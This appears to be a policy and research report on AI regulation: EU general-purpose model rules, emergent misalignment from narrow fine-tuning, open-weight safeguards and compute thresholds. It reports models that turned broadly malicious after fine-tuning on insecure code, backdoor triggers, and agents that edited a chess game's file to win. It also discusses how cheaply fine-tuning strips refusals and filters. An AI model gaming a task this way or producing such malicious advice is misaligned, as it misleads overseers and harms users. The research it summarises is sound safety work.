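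- Its training took more than 10²³ FLOP.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the rule that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, such a model would read

10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens

or about 17 trillion. The larger GPT-3 model, at about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, would be three times over the line. The second condition reflects the Commission's view that language confers an unusually wide range of abilities, because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

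Compute is easy to estimate, but the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that passes the test is still outside the category if it can do only a narrow set of tasks competently, and a model that fails it is inside if it turns out to be general. The guidelines work through several cases:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Passes the test? | General-purpose? |
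|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad internet text | 10²⁴ | yes | likely |
| Language model with a limited range of abilities | 10²² | no | no |
| Speech transcription | 10²⁴ | yes | no, if it can only transcribe |
| Songs from written prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | yes | no, if it can only make music |
| Chess or video games | 10²⁴ | no | no |
| Weather forecasting | 10²⁴ | no | no |

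The list does not include a translation model, but the transcription example suggests how the Commission would treat one. If a company trained it from scratch on pairs of texts with 10²⁴ FLOP, it would pass the test because it writes text, but fall outside the category because it could only translate. Drexler's imagined translator, with its superhuman knowledge of the world, might also fall outside the category if nobody could get it to do anything else. A chatbot instructed to translate would remain in the category, since the model can still competently do many other things.

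A game-playing system is easier to classify. A chess program does not meet the test for general-purpose AI, however much computation went into it, because it cannot produce any of the listed outputs. Its narrow ability confirms this result. A general language model that can also play chess is still general-purpose.

Suppose a firm takes a general model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tunes it for lawyers with 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.1% as much. The original model is still general-purpose, and its developer keeps its duties. The firm takes on none of a model provider's duties. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a firm takes them on only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original developer made the lawyers' version itself, the guidelines would treat it as a further stage in the same model's lifecycle.

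This legal boundary is sensible because a developer cannot make a general model narrow by selling it to one profession, and the original developer stays responsible for the underlying model's abilities. Similarly, under the guidelines, a developer cannot take a model out of the class above 10²⁵ FLOP by pointing to measures that reduce its risk. Two weaknesses remain. None of the worked examples covers a narrow model that someone later extends. The firm that adapted the model for lawyers also has no duty as a model provider to find out how its small change affected the model's other behaviour.

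### Insecure code and broad misalignment

A small change to a model can have wide effects. In an experiment first posted in February 2025 and later published in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. For instance, the code might copy a file as requested but let anyone change the copy.

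After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on tasks similar to those in its training data. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In one answer, it recommended that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer, and in others it declared that AIs should enslave humans.

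Three comparisons help to identify the cause:

- Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not become misaligned like this, so the effect did not come from fine-tuning on code as such.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but showed no similar general malice. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not change in this way if the user in each example had asked for the flaw, say for a class on security.

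The last comparison is the most informative because the code was the same and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. Betley and colleagues concluded that the model was learning from what the answers implied about their writer's intentions.

More capable models gave misaligned answers more often. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and lower for weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, some of which showed almost no effect. Other groups found the effect in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters, and larger models were more affected in most of the families they tested. These groups also produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, with up to 40% of answers misaligned.

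Even fine-tuning on lists of numbers made GPT-4o give some misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, which led it to favour numbers such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences. The new copy gave misaligned answers mainly when a question had the same format as the training data, so a company that tested only with ordinary questions could have missed most of the problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message.

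The experiments by Betley and colleagues show that a narrow change to a general model can have broad effects. They do not show that fine-tuning on ordinary legal or medical work makes a model malicious. Much of the training data was artificial and consistently bad, and the secure-code models are evidence that good data need not have this effect. Betley and colleagues also acknowledge that the eight questions are a poor guide to how much harm these models would do in practice.

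### Why the effect spreads and what reduces it

The leading explanation is that a language model has learned to write as many kinds of character, and that training on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. The researchers compared the features before and after fine-tuning, and one that they called a "toxic persona" stood out. Strengthening it artificially made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better.

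This explains how insecure code could affect advice about a marriage, since both draw on the same feature. Safety training is not the source of the problem, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, although they had to place their questions inside a programming task because the model answered everything with code. It is still unclear why a given fine-tuning run affects some answers much more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

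Stopping training early does not reliably prevent the wider misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues tracked an open-weight model during fine-tuning and saw no simple point at which it had learned the task but not the misbehaviour. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules to find a run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned, but found no strong example.

Improving the training data is a more reliable safeguard. OpenAI's researchers found that broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Further training on a small amount of harmless data could reverse it, even if the data was unrelated to ethics. A firm that specialises a model can therefore protect itself with fairly little extra training if it knows there is a problem.

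Another remedy is to add an instruction during training that accounts for the bad examples. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and left it out when they used the model. The instruction could account for the bad answers, so training put less pressure on the model to change its usual behavior. The model still learned the narrow task but gave far fewer misaligned answers outside it.

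The right prompt may still bring out the misbehaviour, though. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined fine-tuning that led some models to identify as Adolf Hitler. One inoculation instruction asked the model to reply as a well-known twentieth-century person might. Without any prompt, models trained with this instruction never claimed to be Hitler, and 2% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. When given the instruction again, they identified as Hitler 90% of the time, and under some other test prompts 13% of their answers were misaligned. In models trained with a different inoculation instruction, even a request to act as a helpful, honest and harmless model made misaligned answers more common.

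A company that fine-tunes a general model for one profession therefore cannot treat a high score on professional tasks as enough evidence that the model is safe. It also needs to test the model on unrelated subjects, in the format of the training data and with the prompts its customers will use. This extra testing removes some of the advantage of a narrow product, which was supposed to need less of it.

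### Systems that are narrow by construction

Some narrow AI systems are not built on a general model. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, searches through possible moves and uses a small neural network to judge the resulting positions. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Both outperform any person at their tasks, but neither can draft an email. The boundary between narrow and general AI holds here because a developer who wanted Stockfish to draft emails would have to replace nearly all of it, which would take about as much work as starting from scratch.

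Biological models have moved further from their original tasks than chess engines have, but within their own subject. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington fine-tuned RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, to create RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. Like RoseTTAFold, RFdiffusion works only within molecular biology. But the change matters for safety because a design tool is more useful than a prediction tool to someone who wants a harmful protein, and making the change required only fine-tuning an existing network.

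Narrow systems can also be dangerous within their own domain. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company reported that they had reversed one setting in their drug-design software so that it rewarded toxic molecules instead of penalising them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, and turning a design into a weapon would have required much more skill and equipment. Even so, a rule that exempted narrow systems would not have covered this software.

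The case for building narrow AI is therefore strongest when the danger is the one that worried Drexler and Aguirre, a system that pursues its own goals across many fields. An AI that has learned only about proteins has no concept of an owner it could deceive. Narrowness protects much less against someone who wants to misuse the AI within its own field.

### When a general agent operates a narrow system

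A narrow program needs no modification to become part of a general system. In the seven-line program, the model's next command could start the chess engine Stockfish as easily as it could list files. The agent would then play the moves Stockfish suggested, and would play better chess than any person even if the language model was a weak player. Setting this up requires installing the engine and perhaps writing a short description of its commands, but no training.

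Chemists have built useful systems this way. In 2024, Andres Bran and colleagues described ChemCrow, which connects GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools. GPT-4 interpreted the request, chose tools and combined their results, while specialised programs did tasks such as predicting reactions and checking the properties of molecules. ChemCrow planned the syntheses of an insect repellent and several catalysts, and a robotic laboratory carried them out. Without the tools, GPT-4 often made confident mistakes on such tasks.

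A combination of AI programs can have properties that none of them has alone. In Aguirre's terms, a protein-design model has great skill in one field but no autonomy or generality. Combining it with a mediocre agent, which has autonomy and generality but lacks that skill, produces an autonomous system with exceptional skill in protein design. A regulator that classified the two programs separately might place both in a low-risk class.

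The combined system also takes its aims from the agent. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave several language models access to a computer and told them to win a chess game against Stockfish. In some runs, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, using knowledge that a computer chess game is stored in a file, edited that file to give themselves a winning position. Stockfish could only choose moves and had no means or reason to edit the file.

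Stockfish, AlphaFold 2 and RFdiffusion are free to download, so anyone can run them on the same machine as an agent. Their developers then cannot see or refuse the agent's requests.

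## Open-weight models made safe before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up every safeguard that runs on its own servers, so any remaining protection must be in the weights. Developers therefore claim either that a released model will not help with serious harm or that it cannot. The two can look alike when the released model is tested, but they differ greatly in how well they survive fine-tuning.

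### Refusal, ignorance and hardening

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, leave dangerous material out of its training data, or harden the model so that later training has less effect on it. These protections differ in strength. Suppose a company wants its model to give no help with the card game bridge. If it lets the model read about bridge during pre-training and then teaches it to decline questions about the game, the rules and tactics will still be in the weights, and someone who wants to recover them will only have to change how the model responds. If the company instead removes every page about bridge before training begins, that person will have to collect such pages and teach the model the game.

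Refusal training is the weakest protection, and from 2023 on researchers showed that small amounts of fine-tuning can undo it. Hardening is an attempt to make such changes more difficult. It includes unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, and training a model against simulated tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported that a few steps of fine-tuning, each a single adjustment of the weights, could remove existing refusal and unlearning safeguards. The paper introduced TAR, a method designed to withstand hundreds of steps. Other groups later found that TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

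This is probably because developers usually harden a model after it has learned the material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that developers have trouble removing it afterwards. If the knowledge remains, an attacker has to uncover it but doesn't have to supply it.

### Leaving the material out

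O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether filtering would last longer. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The knowledge they wanted to keep out was biology with possible dangerous uses, and they filtered the training data in two stages:

1. A program checked each document against a list of terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to need a closer look.
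2. A small neural network read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the unwanted subject.

Running the network took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the network and removed every document with too many listed terms, which came to about 8% of the pre-training documents.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for chance, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

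The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as unfiltered models with circuit breaking, a leading hardening method that disrupts a model's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles also quickly removed the effect of circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own business is therefore unlikely to remove the protection by accident.

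Someone who wants to remove it faces a small cost compared with building the model. The models had read 550 billion tokens in training, so the longest attack used

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

as much computation, or about one part in 1,800. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar concession: anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run a few thousand more for very little.

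They think data may be the real obstacle for an attacker. Their collection of harmless stand-in material, which includes their test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. They infer that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the price of the computing. The expertise needed to produce dangerous data might be even harder to get. However, researchers don't yet know how much poor data would weaken an attack.

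### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, then put the questions to their own models with and without the summaries. The filtered models answered well when given the summaries. An agent that searches the web also gets information through its prompt, so a scaffold can supply some of what the filter left out.

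Models with circuit breaking did badly even when given a passage containing the answer, so the two defences work well together. But no model, whatever its defences, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a passage.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the passage without the model. This is a fair reply when the danger lies in a single fact, but it is less convincing when the person needs the model to explain or connect what the search finds.

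Filtering also appears to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers had found that filtering toxic and harmful text out of training data sometimes made models easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, whereas a model can be insulting or go along with a harmful request without such knowledge. The insecure-code experiments fit this explanation, since the training changed models' general behaviour without teaching them about other subjects.

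The researchers tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents containing false biology to the training data, hoping the models would learn the false information. The documents gave no clear extra protection and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents wastes useful text and misses short passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. In a war report that mentions a disease outbreak, their filter would hide the medical words and leave the rest.

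They measured the effect by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, it would need about one 7,000th of the compute they had used. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, with an unfiltered model needing about one 30th of the compute. This measure is the reverse of compute-equivalent gain. The effect grew with model size, so filtering set larger models back more.

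The factor of 7,000 measures how little the released model has learned, not how hard it is to teach. Restoring the ability by fine-tuning took far less training than another full run, but 13 times as many tokens as undoing an unlearning method on a model of the same size. Relative to pre-training compute, though, larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up.

Filtering and refusal training can also support each other, even though a model might seem to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise questions it should refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the one trained with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model trained with whole documents removed was poor at distinguishing medical questions from others and refused many harmless ones too.

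Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. Their models trained normally on the text that remained, but after every 50 steps they took one step designed to make them worse at predicting the removed medical documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

- learning: θ ← θ − η ∇L(remaining text)
- suppression: θ ← θ + cη ∇L(removed text)

Here θ stands for the weights, L is the prediction error, η is the size of a step and c sets the strength of the suppression. They defined resistance as the smallest number of fine-tuning tokens n such that

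L(protected model after n tokens) ≤ L(unfiltered model)

where L is now the error on medical papers that neither model has seen. With about a billion parameters, a model protected by document filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens to catch up. Adding unlearning after training raised this to 150,000, and filtering tokens instead of documents gave 230,000. With suppression during training it was 2.09 million, more than 20 times the figure for filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may be larger still in models of commercial size.

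Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about as much text as 15 or 20 novels, and about 0.01% of the model's training data. On medical questions, the lead over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of a longer attack. These totals are not comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, which may happen well before it can answer difficult questions about them.

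### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion in August 2025. It had trained the models to refuse harmful requests and had filtered some hazardous material from their data, but it assumed that other people would try to undo this. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before release whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In the company's safety policy, "High" capability in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

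Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to answer both questions by acting as attackers. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Further training brought refusals close to zero while leaving general ability intact. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and expert material, and another for cybersecurity, with practice challenges of the kind used in hacking competitions.

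The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with browsing. OpenAI had already judged its o3 model to be below the High level.

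The cybersecurity version hardly improved. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused those tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or wasting time on slow commands. In the most realistic exercises, which simulated a computer network, no model succeeded without hints.

This test measures the model a determined attacker would have, so it is much more informative than a refusal rate. It is also close to the standard for inability in *Safety Cases*. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that someone else might get more out of the model. Their training sets were fairly small and their scaffolds simple, and they did not try restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out. But they gave the competing open models no special training, so the test probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

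The results also suggest that mild filtering does little, because a model can still learn from the data that remains. OpenAI had cut several sets of biology-related data in gpt-oss's training by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability whose data had no such cut.

Comparing a release with existing models measures its marginal risk, and OpenAI emphasised this more than in earlier releases because it could do so little after publishing the weights. However, small increases add up. If each new open model scored three points above the best one before it, every developer could call its own contribution minor, but ten releases would raise the best available score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend considering absolute risk too. They also expected that even small open models might reach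 the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Evo 2

Filtering training data should be easier for a narrow model, because its developers can remove a whole class of data without weakening its general abilities. Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute and its collaborators, learned to predict genetic sequences from more than 100,000 species. Its developers published the weights, code and training data. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), they excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data and ensured the model would not give productive answers about them.

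Excluding the data weakened the model's performance on related tasks, as Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) note in *The time window before biological AI spreads*. But *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, an outside test by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, found that a small, inexpensive amount of further training restored some ability. It also found that the released model's internal activity already carried useful information about the excluded subject, though its ordinary outputs did not show it. A second test, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also found that fine-tuning partly restored what the filter had removed.

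These results do not show that Evo 2 is dangerous. Wei and colleagues describe its predictions on the excluded subject as too modest and unreliable to be easily misused. Maiwald and colleagues add that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the tests cannot show how much of the lost ability came back.

To fill that gap, Maiwald and colleagues trained matched models of protein sequences, with and without one broad class of proteins in the training data. Leaving out the class reduced performance on it, especially in larger models, and barely changed performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning then recovered nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning cost at most about $80 and used no more than about 0.4% of the original training compute.

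Larger models needed more training to recover, both in absolute terms and as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford had found that this share fell with size in language models. Filtering might therefore become a serious obstacle in much larger biological models. However, Maiwald and colleagues did not count the effort of finding suitable data, and they measured only how well the models made predictions, not whether anyone could do harm with them.

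Evo 2's developers say they aimed to avoid spreading dangerous abilities through an open model, but they acknowledge that fine-tuning can partly undo the data exclusion. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black judge Evo 2's present risk to be low because other public models already do better, but they warn that coding agents are reducing the skill needed to reverse data filtering. They would rely more on checking who gets access to powerful biological models and on protecting the most sensitive data. Maiwald and colleagues also favour such controls, because their models needed examples from the missing class to predict it well.

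### What it costs to undo each protection

The protections differ mainly in what an attacker has to add:

| Protection | What the attacker must supply | Effort in published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | a change in behaviour | a small amount of fine-tuning |
| Hardening after training | a change in behaviour, since most of the knowledge remains | usually several hundred steps or fewer |
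| Thorough filtering of text | the missing knowledge, in training data or in the prompt | up to 10,000 steps; under $100 of computing, plus the data |
| Filtering with suppression | the missing knowledge | about 20 times the tokens needed after filtering alone, in a model with a billion parameters |

The tests used different models and stopped at different levels of recovery, so the rows give only a rough order. Filtering clearly makes the boundary harder to cross, but crossing it still takes very little compute compared with training a model. Most of the remaining protection comes from the difficulty of obtaining the right data, which varies by subject.

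Once one person removes a protection, they can publish the altered weights, and anyone who downloads them may not need to repeat the work. Wallace and colleagues mention that many open models already have public "uncensored" versions. A protection that would stop 99 attackers in 100 may therefore fail completely if the hundredth shares the result.

### A release that nobody can reverse

The case for publishing weights is that most researchers could never afford to build such models. Evo 2 predicted with over 90% accuracy which mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer were harmless, and Arc Institute expects other scientists to build more specialised tools on it. Open models also spread control of the technology beyond a few companies.

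Open weights also help safety research, because outsiders can test a developer's claims. Independent groups could discover the weakness in Evo 2's filter only because they had the weights. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could study them, but held back the text they had filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues, who had shown that their filter took few resources to reverse, released neither their models nor the data they had removed.

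The argument against releasing a model's weights is that the decision is final. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers "lose control" once they publish the weights. A company can correct or withdraw a closed model when someone finds a new attack, and it can still decide to publish the weights later. With an open model, it can only publish an improved version and hope that people stop using the old one. OpenAI's test could cover the fine-tuning methods and scaffolds of 2025, but people can apply any later method to the same weights.

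Delaying a release also makes researchers and doctors wait for a useful tool, and it achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Trump and colleagues argue that holding back a biological model is worthwhile only if outside experts use the time to improve defences. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary cybersecurity scheme that gives the government access to some frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Trump and colleagues think that checking a biological model may take longer, and they propose that the delay last until the experts have finished specific jobs, such as an independent audit or an update to the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

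## Frontier models defined by training compute

A government that wants to check powerful models before their release has to choose which ones, because it cannot test them all. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have therefore used training compute to pick out a few, placing extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of FLOP to train. The weakness of this boundary is that people can make a model more capable in ways that add little or nothing to the count.

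### Why laws count training compute

Large training runs need chips that a developer must reserve in advance, so the developer can estimate training compute before there is a model whose abilities anyone could test. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. Compute has also been a fair guide to ability. Models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, by an amount that researchers can forecast, and this regularity is called a scaling law.

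The European Commission (2025) gives developers a formula for estimating compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is a chip's top speed and U is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 50% of that speed, one chip performs about 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days.

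The legal thresholds can therefore be compared with three stricter ones from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) draft international agreement, which Ruiloba Portilla (2026) lists in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it | H100 chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI proposal: developers must declare the run, get approval and accept oversight | 3 |
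| 10²³ | MIRI proposal: ban on further training of an existing model | 26 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI proposal: ban on the training run | 260 |
| 10²⁵ | European Union: presumption that the model is among the most advanced | 2,600 |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York: the model counts as a frontier model | 26,000 |

Models trained with more compute are not always more capable. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI used less compute to train it. Some fairly capable models also fall below the European threshold. Ruiloba Portilla uses Epoch AI's estimate that training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the threshold. Yet when OpenAI fine-tuned that model for biology and gave it a web browser, it did about as well as the company's o3 on outside tests.

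A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year. Pistillo and Villalobos found around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2024 and none known to be above 10²⁶. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10²⁵ by June 2025. Better training methods make models more capable at the same compute, so models just below the threshold improve too.

### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for models on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to qualify. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that figure, which can be before training ends. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect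 the weights from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider can challenge the presumption with evidence, such as test scores, that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider has to prove the point, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. This power could cover a model that became dangerous through modifications that required little compute. But officials would first have to notice the model, and a designation takes effect only when they inform the provider.

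The European Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time, and it states in its published FAQ that it must adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technology requires. Raising the threshold would keep the class small, but a model could then leave the class because better ones had appeared, even though it could do as much harm as before.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model. Those with annual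 revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

California has no equivalent of Europe's power to designate models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed models below the compute threshold from the bill and deleted the Attorney General's power to change which developers it covers. The state's technology department makes annual recommendations instead, so a very capable model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP stays outside the law until the legislature acts on its recommendations.

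New York first tried a wider definition. The bill that the New York State Senate passed, and that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered two kinds of frontier model:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at a compute cost above $100 million
- a model made by distilling one of those, at a compute cost above $5 million

If 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million, $5 million buys about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the second clause set a threshold for distilled models about 20 times lower than the one for other models. It still left out distillation that cost less than $5 million and any student whose teacher was below the main threshold. An earlier text of the bill defined distillation narrowly, as supervised learning that gives a smaller model similar abilities to a larger one. Under that definition, a company could have argued that a student trained by reinforcement learning, or one noticeably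 weaker than its teacher, did not count as distilled.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that removed the distillation clause and the cost tests. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has almost the same definition as California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

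California had considered a more detailed rule for modified models in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Less fine-tuning would have produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The bill therefore dealt explicitly with scaffolds, but it linked them to the original model instead of adding to the compute count.

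### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to get around a compute threshold: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a smaller one, and using more inference. They wrote mainly about the AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Existing laws work well for developers that fine-tune their own models. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model counts as a frontier model under California law and, from 2027, under New York law. European providers must also add up the compute from all stages.

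It is harder to decide what should happen when a different firm does the fine-tuning. Under the European guidelines, that firm becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the line is

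10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which would keep about 870 H100 chips busy for 90 days. Typical fine-tuning, at 1% of the original compute or less, falls far below the line:

| Original model | One-third line | Fine-tuning at 1% | Fine-tuning at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10²² | 10²⁰ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²¹ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²² |

A firm at 1% could therefore do 33 times as much fine-tuning before reaching the threshold, and a firm at 0.01% could do 3,300 times as much. The Commission concedes that few modifications may qualify at present and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". It chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed one would have been stricter for firms that modify large models.

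The Commission reasons that a modification using more than a third of the original model's training compute changes the risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is doubtful. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and, with very little training, changed its answers on unrelated subjects. Removing a model's refusals takes an even smaller fraction of pre-training compute. Compute is a poor measure of such changes because they alter how a model uses abilities it already has.

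A regulator could still look beyond the one-third threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the degree of modification as something to assess case by case. But in its own FAQ, the Commission treats one-third as a firm line and adds that most fine-tuning will fall below it, so a small firm would reasonably rely on that.

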